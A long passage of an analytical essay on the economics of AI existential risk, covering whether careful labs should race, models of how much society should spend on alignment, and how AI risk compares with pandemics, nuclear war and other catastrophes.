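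Grace also argues that a year's delay, besides giving people time to act, can make a second delay possible, because governments may change and the public may become more worried during that year. Bostrom's worry about pausing too early is the opposite, and which of them is right probably depends on whether people learn something alarming during the first delay.

### "Someone else will build it"

AI companies that take the risk seriously often defend their work by arguing that if AGI is coming anyway, it is better for careful developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. The premise that AGI is coming anyway doesn't support this conclusion on its own, because a company could be right that others would build AGI without it and still be making AGI arrive several years earlier.

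The defence also depends on how much a careful company speeds up AGI by joining the race. Suppose that AGI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe if a careful developer builds it first and a 15% risk if a careless one does. If the company raises the chance that a careful developer wins by 20 percentage points, this alone lowers the risk by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If each year of lost time adds half a point of risk, as in the worked example, the company lowers the risk overall only if it brings AGI forward by less than four years.

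Now suppose that competition makes the company cut corners, so that its own AGI would carry a risk of 12%. Its presence then lowers the risk by only 0.6 points, and it does harm if it brings AGI forward by more than about 14 months. A new competitor with excellent researchers and billions of dollars could plausibly speed it up that much, especially if its success draws in other investors. So the defence depends heavily on how careful the company would remain when being careful threatened its lead, and its good intentions when it was founded are weak evidence about that.

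A company at the frontier may also benefit by studying the most capable models, influencing regulation, and perhaps pausing when it is ahead. But Grace doubts that it matters much who turns on a system that nobody can control. If the developers don't know how to align AGI, a careful company that builds it first has the same unsolved problem as a careless one.

She also built a simple model in which two developers divide their effort between speed and safety. The first puts all its effort into speed. The second starts with an even chance of winning, which falls to zero if it works only on safety, but half of its safety work also benefits its rival. In one of her examples, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The second developer still does best in the model by giving up the race and working entirely on safety, though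 many people would expect it to race.

That result depends on the rival using the safety research. If racing developers would adopt only a fifth of it, the case for giving up the race is weaker. A company that wants to justify staying at the frontier should therefore be able to explain why it can't achieve the same thing by giving away its safety methods, and what it would do if its rivals agreed to slow down.

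## How much a society should spend if AI cannot be stopped

A society that can't stop AGI can still pay to make it less dangerous. Economists have estimated how much it should spend, using methods that governments already apply to road safety and air pollution. Their estimates range from nothing to most of what people consume. Some count only people who already exist, so accepting them doesn't require caring about future generations.

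### From the value of a life to a budget

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year, in return for an extra $1,000. On average, one more of them dies, and together they receive an extra $10 million. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It isn't what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. American agencies use figures of around $10 million.

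Jones (2025) applies this price to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP. He compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back economic activity in response, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP, though he accepts there is little reason to think this was the ideal amount.

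In his 2024 model, Jones asked whether AI's benefits justify its risks. In this one, he assumes AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

A typical person has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, everyone dies with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

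*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*,

where *u*(*c*) is the well-being that comes from consumption, *V* is the well-being in the rest of the person's life if there is no catastrophe, and *β* discounts *V* because it comes later. At the best *x*, the last dollar spent on safety does exactly as much good as the last dollar consumed:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*.

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c* gives a rule for the ratio of safety spending to consumption:

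*x*/*c* = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years, expressed in years of present consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With a risk of 1% and a cautious guess of 0.01 for effectiveness, Jones gets

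0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

This is only a rough guide, because effectiveness and risk both depend on how much the society is already spending. To find the best budget, Jones needs a curve that relates spending to risk.

### What the model recommends

Jones assumes that money can remove only part of the risk, and that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left. In his baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half a percentage point, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that. The baseline covers ten years and gives no weight to future people. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

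| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5 |

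Modest concern means counting one future generation the size of the present population. The society should spend less if money is much less effective than in the baseline, because it gets little in return. It should also spend less if money is much more effective, because a smaller sum achieves most of the benefit.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

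To get these averages, Jones finds the best budget in each run for a society that knows how large the risk is and how well spending works. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either. Its best choice may differ from the average of the best choices under certainty, so the averages are not quite recommendations. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that he can't give the exact right number, but that it is far higher than present spending.

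### When the best budget is zero

A society should spend nothing on safety if even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

*ξ* × *T* × *WTP* < 1.

Here *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and *T* is the number of years. *WTP* (willingness to pay) is the most people would give up to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline it is 0.6, which is half a percent of the roughly 120 years of consumption that a life is worth after ten years of ageing and some discounting. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%.

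Effectiveness is the least certain of these inputs. Economists have decades of evidence on the value of a statistical life, and their estimates mostly differ by a factor of two or three. Estimates of the risk are much less reliable, but thousands of researchers have given one. Jones has no data on effectiveness and tries values from 0% to 99%. Nobody has spent trillions of dollars on AI safety, and the record of a field with a few hundred people is weak evidence of what that much money would achieve. Yet changing the assumed effectiveness can reduce optimal spending from a tenth of GDP to nothing.

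The shape of Jones's curve is also a guess. In the worked example with logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year lowers the risk by 2.6 in a million. For 330 million Americans, that means about 860 lives saved in expectation, worth $8.6 billion, from a year of work that might cost $1 million. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 million lowers the risk by only about 1 in 9 billion, over 20,000 times less. He is asking about budgets of trillions, so a low average return is reasonable. But his curve does not allow for an early stage in which a small field makes rapid progress, so a society could have good reason to spend a few billion dollars on alignment even if the optimal spending in his model were zero.

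### Counting the cost of every year

The March 2025 version of the model also seems to undercount the cost. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000 and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, someone would pay at most $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, so they shouldn't pay more than about $33,000 for this reduction.

The problem appears to be that the model counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. Correcting this has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the initial risk by ten. The baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3 (or 0.42 without Jones's approximation), so the best budget is zero. The 1.8% from the simple rule becomes 0.18% a year over a decade, and the best budget would be zero in many more of the simulations.

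Spending can still be worthwhile, but only if the initial risk is higher, above about 2.4% when the other baseline assumptions stay the same. Jones's figure of 8.3% of GDP then corresponds to an initial risk of 5% instead of 0.5%, and his 15.8% corresponds to a risk of 10%. Those two risk levels are the median answers from the last two large surveys of AI researchers, though the surveys did not ask specifically about the next ten years. Someone who accepts those answers and expects the danger within a decade should still favour a very large budget.

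Concern for future people also makes a larger difference after the correction. At a 1% risk, the modest concern in Jones's example raises the best budget from zero to about 5% of GDP. The case for spending based on present lives alone is therefore weaker than Jones suggests at a 1% risk, and much stronger at 5% or more.

### The price of removing the risk completely

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even larger number by asking a different question. They assume that nobody can halt AI, and that it takes over the world's important decisions and makes the economy grow by 30% a year. People enjoy ever-growing abundance if its goals fit with human flourishing, but everyone dies at once if they don't. They calculate that a planner acting for humanity would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, for ever, to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

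This uses logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Let *C0* be present consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is worth nothing, *g* the growth rate and *ρ* the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Well-being after *t* years is ln *C0* + *gt*, and its discounted total over all future years is

*W* = (ln *C0*)/*ρ* + *g*/*ρ*².

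A probability *p* of immediate extinction costs *pW*. Giving up a fraction *f* of consumption for ever costs −ln(1 − *f*)/*ρ*. The planner is indifferent when these are equal, which gives

*f* = 1 − exp(−*p* × (ln *C0* + *g*/*ρ*)).

With *p* = 0.1, *g* = 0.3, *ρ* = 0.03 and ln *C0* = 10.76, the exponent is −2.076 and *f* is 87.5%. People would keep an eighth of their consumption, but at 30% growth it would return to today's level in about seven years and later far exceed it.

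The value of *C0* is harder to accept. A logarithm of 10.76 means that people now consume about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, that level is $1 a year. Nobody could survive on that, yet Growiec and Prettner describe *C0* as a minimum subsistence level.

Raising the level lowers the willingness to pay only slightly, because nearly half of the exponent comes from growth. It matters much more for their other question, which is how much risk the planner should accept if humanity can still choose whether to build the AI. The table gives both answers for a person who consumes $47,000 a year:

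| Life is worth nothing at | Share of consumption to remove a 10% risk | Highest acceptable risk from building AI |
|---|---|---|
| $1 a year | 87.5% | 0.28% |
| $100 a year | 80% | 2.8% |
| $1,000 a year | 75% | 9% |
| $10,000 a year | 68% | 30% |

The last column uses the level of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. At that level, well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer. If life is worth nothing at $1 a year, a person with $47,000 already has 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being. AI can hardly improve such a life, so almost no risk is worth taking. (One sentence of the paper misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%.) Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and with it the planner would accept a risk of up to 45%.

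Growiec and Prettner also consider disasters that come later. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner with realistic risk aversion would build it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the risk kept rising as people got richer, the planner would never build it. But these results also assume the $1 level, so the planner is probably too cautious.

The 87.5% figure applies to removing the risk completely, which alignment research doesn't offer. If a research programme were certain to lower the risk from 10% to 9%, the same reasoning would justify giving up about 20% of consumption for it. If the programme had no effect, it would be worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in alignment research is "colossal". They may well be right, for the reasons in the worked example, but their conclusion also depends on how much the research reduces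 the risk, which their model doesn't estimate.

Timing is also a problem, because the planner starts paying when AI takes over and continues forever, while alignment research has to happen beforehand. A society could pay for this year's research out of the abundance that AI might bring later only if someone lent it the money.

In an earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to prevent it. The formula shows a mild version of this. A constant extinction risk from other causes acts like a higher discount rate, so an extra risk of 2% a year would raise *ρ* from 3% to 5% and lower the willingness to pay from 87.5% to 81%.

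### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, makes a more modest argument based on the lives of people alive today. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

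Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill more than half of the world's population, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

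So the package passes the cost-benefit test even on pessimistic assumptions about money. With assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, its benefits are over 20 times its cost. But the size of the reduction is again a guess. They defend the figure of 0.1 points by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible, but if the true figure were 0.05 points, the package would fail on the pessimistic assumptions.

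One advantage of this calculation over Jones's is that the sums are small. The package costs each American about $1,200 and lowers their risk of death by about 5 in 10,000. People make choices of that size when they accept a dangerous job or buy a safer car, so economists have some idea how people value such risks. Paying $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk is well outside that range, and many people couldn't afford it.

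However, nearly all the money in the package goes to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. On their pessimistic assumptions, that spending is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by about 15 in a million. In the worked example, six researcher-years would be enough to lower it by that much.

Shulman and Thornley want governments to use cost-benefit analysis instead of longtermist analysis. If the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that believed this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would soon remove that government. Cost-benefit analysis limits spending because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety.

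They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. This claim depends on whether the cheap measures remove most of the risk that any measures could. If alignment cost ten times what present people would pay to protect themselves, the two policies would have very different results.

A single country's cost-benefit analysis also leaves out most of the people its spending would protect. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their pessimistic figures, it isn't worthwhile for the United States alone. It would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost, although each would still prefer the others to pay.

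### How much the field could absorb

One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computers and support staff, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 researchers. The count from September 2025 found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety. If the field grew by 21% a year, it would take about 33 years to reach 310,000.

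If governments offered the whole sum at once, much of it would probably go to higher salaries for the same people, or to existing projects relabelled as safety work. Shulman and Thornley allow $10 billion, which is about $1 billion a year, or roughly 1/300 of Jones's 1%. Their figure is a rough allowance, not a measurement of what the field could use, but it seems much closer to what people could spend well in the next year or two.

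Some spending doesn't depend on hiring people. The AI researchers in the August 2026 study cost $4 an hour. At that rate, $310 billion would buy about 39 million full-time years of work, but there would still be a shortage of people qualified to direct the AI researchers and check their work.

A society can also pay for safety by giving up income. Most of the 4% of GDP in Jones's Covid example was lost business rather than research spending. A rule that made companies test each new model for an extra three months might cost tens of billions of dollars in delayed sales without requiring many new researchers. A society can do this even if AGI is certain to arrive, provided the rule covers enough developers to stop careless ones from taking the lead.

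A government that accepts the argument from present lives can start spending before it settles on a percentage of GDP. At $10 million a life, the benefit to Americans alone justifies an extra $1 billion if it lowers the risk of extinction by 3 in 10 million. The government could begin with the best projects available, pay to train people who can supervise others, and keep raising the budget as long as new projects seem likely to meet that threshold.

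## Comparing alignment with nuclear war, pandemics and other risks

A government or donor with a fixed safety budget still has to divide it among the threats that could destroy humanity. Assuming that AGI will arrive affects the division because AGI is a step risk, which comes from a single transition, while nuclear war and pandemics are state risks, which build up over time but may stop doing so once AGI arrives.

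Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), writing that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually and that superintelligence would help reduce other risks. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, compared AI with molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom. He argued that if people develop nanotechnology first and survive, they still have to face AI, whereas if they succeed with AI first, they can use it to deal with nanotechnology. Bostrom returned to the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), using the distinction between state and step risks.

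Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction and AI carries 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If AI comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80%.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked which technology should come first, but the same reasoning applies to budgets. Work on pandemics would protect humanity only until AGI arrives, because after that an aligned AGI would prevent pandemics and a misaligned one would have made them irrelevant.

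### Ord's estimates if AGI is ten years away

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He has since changed his estimates slightly. On the original figures, unaligned AI is 3 times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe, and 100 times as likely as nuclear war.

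Now suppose that AGI will arrive in ten years and that the hazard rate for pandemics is constant. The pandemic risk before arrival is then

1 − (29/30)^(10/100) = 0.34%.

The same calculation for nuclear war gives 0.01%. The risk from AI stays at 10%, because people face it when AGI arrives, however soon that is. By these estimates, AI is about 30 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and 1,000 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

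The ratio rises in this calculation because the other risks have less time to build up, not because AI has become more dangerous. It therefore depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI were 50 years away, the pandemic risk before arrival would be 1.7% and the ratio would be 6. Someone who is certain that AGI will come but has no idea when can't use the figure of 30.

### What forecasters think

Ord's numbers are one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and tried to persuade each other. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting what other participants would say. They defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

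The table gives the median estimates of extinction risk by 2100, next to Ord's estimates of existential risk. Every second row assumes that AGI arrives in ten years and that the other hazard rates stay constant. The experts specialize in the risk concerned.

| | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, over a century | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Ord, AGI in ten years | 10% | 0.34% | 0.01% |
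| Experts, by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Experts, AGI in ten years | 3% | 0.13% | 0.07% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Superforecasters, AGI in ten years | 0.38% | 0.0013% | 0.0095% |

AI is the largest risk in every row. The experts' estimate of AI risk is eight times the superforecasters', but both groups rate AI as about five times as dangerous as nuclear war by 2100, and about 40 times if AGI is ten years away. They disagree about which risk comes second. The superforecasters think extinction from nuclear war is about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. The experts think extinction from a pathogen is more likely, and Ord rates engineered pandemics as about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

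The order of the risks also changes for smaller disasters. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 2.1% for AI. Over ten years, the nuclear figure falls to about 0.5%. Assuming that AGI is near would therefore put AI ahead, even for someone who cares mainly about mass death, if all of the 2.1% risk falls in the next decade. However, the superforecasters gave AI only a 0.01% chance of causing such a disaster by 2030.

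There are good reasons to distrust all these numbers. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within two years. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the AI estimates may be out of date.

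*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the results, reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

In a separate survey of the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expects the difference to be smaller among people used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold difference would matter for risks this small.

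### If AGI leaves other dangers in place

The ratio of 30 assumes that aligned AGI ends the risk of pandemics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against the view that everything depends on alignment and that aligned AI would solve all our other problems. AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce decades of scientific and technological progress in a much shorter time. Some of that progress could lead to new weapons, including biological ones.

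Suppose AGI arrives in ten years, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it, and some of the present pandemic hazard remains for the rest of the century. On Ord's figures, this gives:

| Share of the pandemic hazard that remains | Total pandemic risk over the century | AI risk divided by pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34% | 30 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 16 |
| 50% | 1.7% | 6 |
| All | 3.0% | 3 |

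If AGI removed only half of the hazard, most of the effect of assuming an early arrival would disappear. But present work can reduce the later risk only if its effects last. A stockpile of masks will probably have expired by then, while a treaty or a ban on dangerous experiments might still be in force.

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be able to solve nearly any problem that creative thinking or moving atoms can solve. He calls absolute power a conservative assumption for designing safe AI, because a design that would harm people if the AI had such power is a bad design. But the assumption isn't conservative for dividing a budget, because a donor who neglects pandemics in the expectation that AGI will be all-powerful has made a serious mistake if it turns out to be only very capable.

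Yudkowsky also observes that attack usually takes less sophistication than defence. People invented guns centuries before bulletproof vests, and used smallpox as a weapon before they had a vaccine. If this stays true with AGI, defenders will need much better AI than attackers, or some way of keeping attackers from using theirs. The second is partly a political problem, which more capable AI may not solve.

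### If AI makes the other risks worse first

*Stable and Unstable Risks* points out that international politics can change nuclear risk dramatically, so it doesn't build up steadily the way the risk of an asteroid impact does. A few weeks of crisis can contain more risk than decades of peace. According to Ord, leaders during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 thought the chance of nuclear war was between 10% and 50%.

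The years before AGI may be unusually dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They also expect AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists to make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. If half of Ord's pandemic risk for the century falls in the ten years before AGI, the pandemic risk in those years is about 1.7% instead of 0.34%, and AI risk is 6 times as large instead of 30 times.

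Alignment research may do little to reduce the risk of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. A model that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a terrorist than one that doesn't. Training the model to refuse would help, but so would screening orders for synthetic DNA, which biosecurity specialists already know how to do.

Competition over AGI could itself start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence in which countries sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. A sabotaged country might slow down, but it could also retaliate. People who expect an unstoppable race therefore have more reason than others to work on preventing war.

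### How a war or pandemic could affect AGI

A disaster that humanity survives can also raise the conditional risk from AI. After a war, governments might rush AGI into military use, refuse to share safety research, or lose the ability to negotiate.

Suppose a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would raise the conditional risk from 10% to 15%. The superforecasters' estimates imply about a 0.5% chance of such a war in the next ten years. The war's effect on AGI then adds 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 percentage points of risk, which is 2.5 times Ord's estimate of 0.01% for the direct risk over the same period.

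Smaller wars are more likely. If a conventional war between the United States and China had a 5% chance of happening before AGI and also raised the conditional risk by five points, it would add 0.25 points, nearly as much as Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics over ten years. Both inputs are invented, but counting only the people a war could kill directly may miss most of its contribution to existential risk.

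A war that destroyed chip factories might delay AGI by years and leave more time for alignment research. But it would probably also disrupt that research, and the survivors might trust each other less, so a donor can't assume that a war would make AGI safer.

AGI's effect on the value of other work is easier to calculate than the reverse. For someone who cares about the long-term future, preventing a pandemic is worth less if AGI is likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards. Pandemic work keeps 90% of its long-term value if AGI, once it arrives, has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, but only 10% if that chance is 90%. The reduction is therefore large only when the estimated AI risk is high, and few forecasters give such high estimates.

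### How much risk a dollar removes

A smaller risk is sometimes the better one to work on. *Existential Risks* notes that people can counter some of the lesser risks fairly cheaply. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over the century. Astronomers can track large asteroids, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it. Nobody has done anything comparable for the alignment of superintelligence.

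To compare causes, we need to know how much people already spend on them. If technical alignment research employs 600 people at $1 million each per year, it costs $600 million a year. The world spends roughly $3 billion a year on securing nuclear materials and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, $10 billion on preparing for pandemics, and over $1 trillion on climate change. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates and depend heavily on what is included.

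Suppose a donor adds $10 million a year to one of these causes for ten years, and that doubling the spending on any cause would remove 10% of its risk. On Ord's figures, with AGI ten years away, the donation would remove about 250 in a million of existential risk if it went to alignment, about 0.5 in a million if it went to pandemics, and about 0.05 in a million if it went to nuclear security. The alignment figure is close to the 260 in a million that 100 researcher-years remove in the worked example. The donation would raise climate spending by less than 0.001%, so its effect on existential risk would be negligible, though the main reason for climate spending is its other benefits.

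Most pandemic spending has other benefits, so counting all of it makes preventing extinction look less neglected than it is. Ord estimated in 2020 that the world spends less than 0.001% of its income on measures aimed specifically at existential risk, or under $1 billion for all such risks together. Most of the $10 billion for pandemics must therefore go to more ordinary outbreaks. If only $200 million a year addresses the worst engineered pandemics, the same donation does about 50 times as much good there as the calculation above suggests.

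The table shows the results under three sets of assumptions. The third combines several changes that favour pandemic work. It assumes that only $200 million of current pandemic spending is relevant, that half of the century's pandemic risk comes before AGI, and that doubling spending removes 20% of pandemic risk but only 5% of AI risk. It also includes the effect of nuclear war on AGI.

| Assumptions | Alignment | Pandemics | Nuclear security | Ranking |
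|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's risks | 250 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Alignment, pandemics, nuclear |
| Superforecasters' risks | 9.5 | 0.002 | 0.05 | Alignment, nuclear, pandemics |
| Ord's AI risk, with changes that favour pandemics | 120 | 260 | 0.2 | Pandemics, alignment, nuclear |

*Risk removed by $10 million a year for ten years, per million*

If every cause is equally tractable, alignment ranks well above the others. Pandemic work ranks first only if several assumptions change, though none of the changes is far-fetched. The most important assumption is how much is already spent on extreme pandemics, because alignment would again rank far ahead if the figure were $10 billion rather than $200 million. A donor comparing the two causes should therefore find out who already works on extreme pandemics before trying to refine Ord's 1 in 30 estimate of the risk.

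There is better evidence that pandemic risk is tractable than that alignment is. People have eradicated smallpox, developed vaccines quickly and contained many outbreaks. *Existential Risks* recommends disease monitoring, stockpiles of treatments and rehearsals for emergency quarantine, on the grounds that measures against ordinary epidemics also help against extreme ones. Health workers can test these measures in real outbreaks and improve them. An engineered pathogen could still defeat measures that work well against influenza, so this experience supports only a moderate estimate of tractability.

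Nuclear security also has a useful record of governments negotiating limits on weapons, inspecting each other's sites and removing nuclear material from vulnerable places. But the absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that any particular programme prevented one, and a small donor may have little influence on the governments that own the weapons. Alignment researchers can run experiments far more often than diplomats can sign treaties, but methods that succeed on present systems may not work on AGI.

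### Whether short timelines make other causes pointless

Some people go further than ranking alignment first and think that work on almost anything else, including global poverty and animal welfare, is pointless if AGI is only a few years away. They argue that AGI will solve these problems if it goes well, and that nobody will be left to benefit if it goes badly. Others add that AGI will change the world so much that people should save their money and make new plans after it arrives.

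The first reason is strongest for slow research that AI could soon do better, and weak for work that helps people quickly. An insecticide-treated bed net lasts about three years, so a donor who expects AGI in five years has no reason to value it less. But a project whose benefits are spread evenly over the next 20 years would lose three-quarters of its value if AGI made it unnecessary after five.

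Even a very capable AI may not solve problems that depend on politics or culture. Effective HIV drugs already exist, but people go without them when governments cut the funding to deliver them. AI might invent cheap meat that requires no animals, or it might make factory farming more profitable. An AI aligned with what most people want today would not necessarily end factory farming, because most people buy its products. Animal advocates may therefore have more reason to act before AGI arrives, while public attitudes can still influence how people use it.

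The second reason is not sufficient on its own. A full-scale nuclear war would also make most other work irrelevant, yet hardly anyone thinks that everyone should work on preventing one. In a discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one commenter accepts that people who think an AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely should focus on preventing it, but adds that tractability and likelihood matter even if a failure of alignment would undermine almost every other cause.

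The uncertainty that might justify postponing work on other risks until AGI arrives also makes present alignment research less reliable, since the systems and laws it assumes may change. When other work is paused, experienced people leave and organisations close. Past predictions of total transformation are also a reason for some caution. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter after the invention of the atomic bomb.

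These replies show that other causes keep some of their value, but a donor needs to know whether they still do more good per dollar than alignment. A cause that keeps 30% of its value would still do three times as much good per dollar as alignment if it did ten times as much before the donor considered AGI. If the two had been equal, the donor should now choose alignment.

Nuclear security and biosecurity also differ from most other causes because AI may make their problems worse before it solves any of them. A donor who expects AGI soon could reasonably cut a 20-year research programme while still funding DNA screening or crisis communication between nuclear powers. If other donors have moved money from these fields into AI, an extra dollar for nuclear security or biosecurity will do more good than it used to.

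## What is gained when an AI catastrophe is avoided

In the expected-value formula, the value of avoiding an AI catastrophe is *Vs* − *Vc*, the difference in value between safe AGI and catastrophe. Comparing causes by how much risk a dollar removes leaves this out. Some philosophers think the difference is so large that reducing existential risk matters more than almost anything else people could do. But aligned AGI doesn't guarantee that humanity will last, or that people will use it well.

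### The case for astronomical stakes

In 2003, Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If 10 billion people could live around each of its roughly 10 trillion stars, each second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Even so, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than developing technology as fast as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has a billion years to use them, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing everything.

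Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare the value of reducing AI risk with that of insecticide-treated bed nets, which save about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next century, and that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. So $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. What this is worth depends on how many people, or conscious AIs, the future would otherwise contain:

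| Expected number of future lives | Equivalent lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (10 billion people a century on Earth for a million years) | 100 |

Even the estimate in the last row is 4,000 times better than the one for bed nets. But the argument requires giving a future life the same weight as a present one. Greaves and MacAskill accept that it would fail if people discounted future well-being even modestly. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much as a life today.

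### If the danger never ends

A civilisation that survives AI can still fall to something else. The philosopher David Thorstad shows how much this matters in *High risk, low reward*. He starts from a model of Ord's in which each century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

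*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

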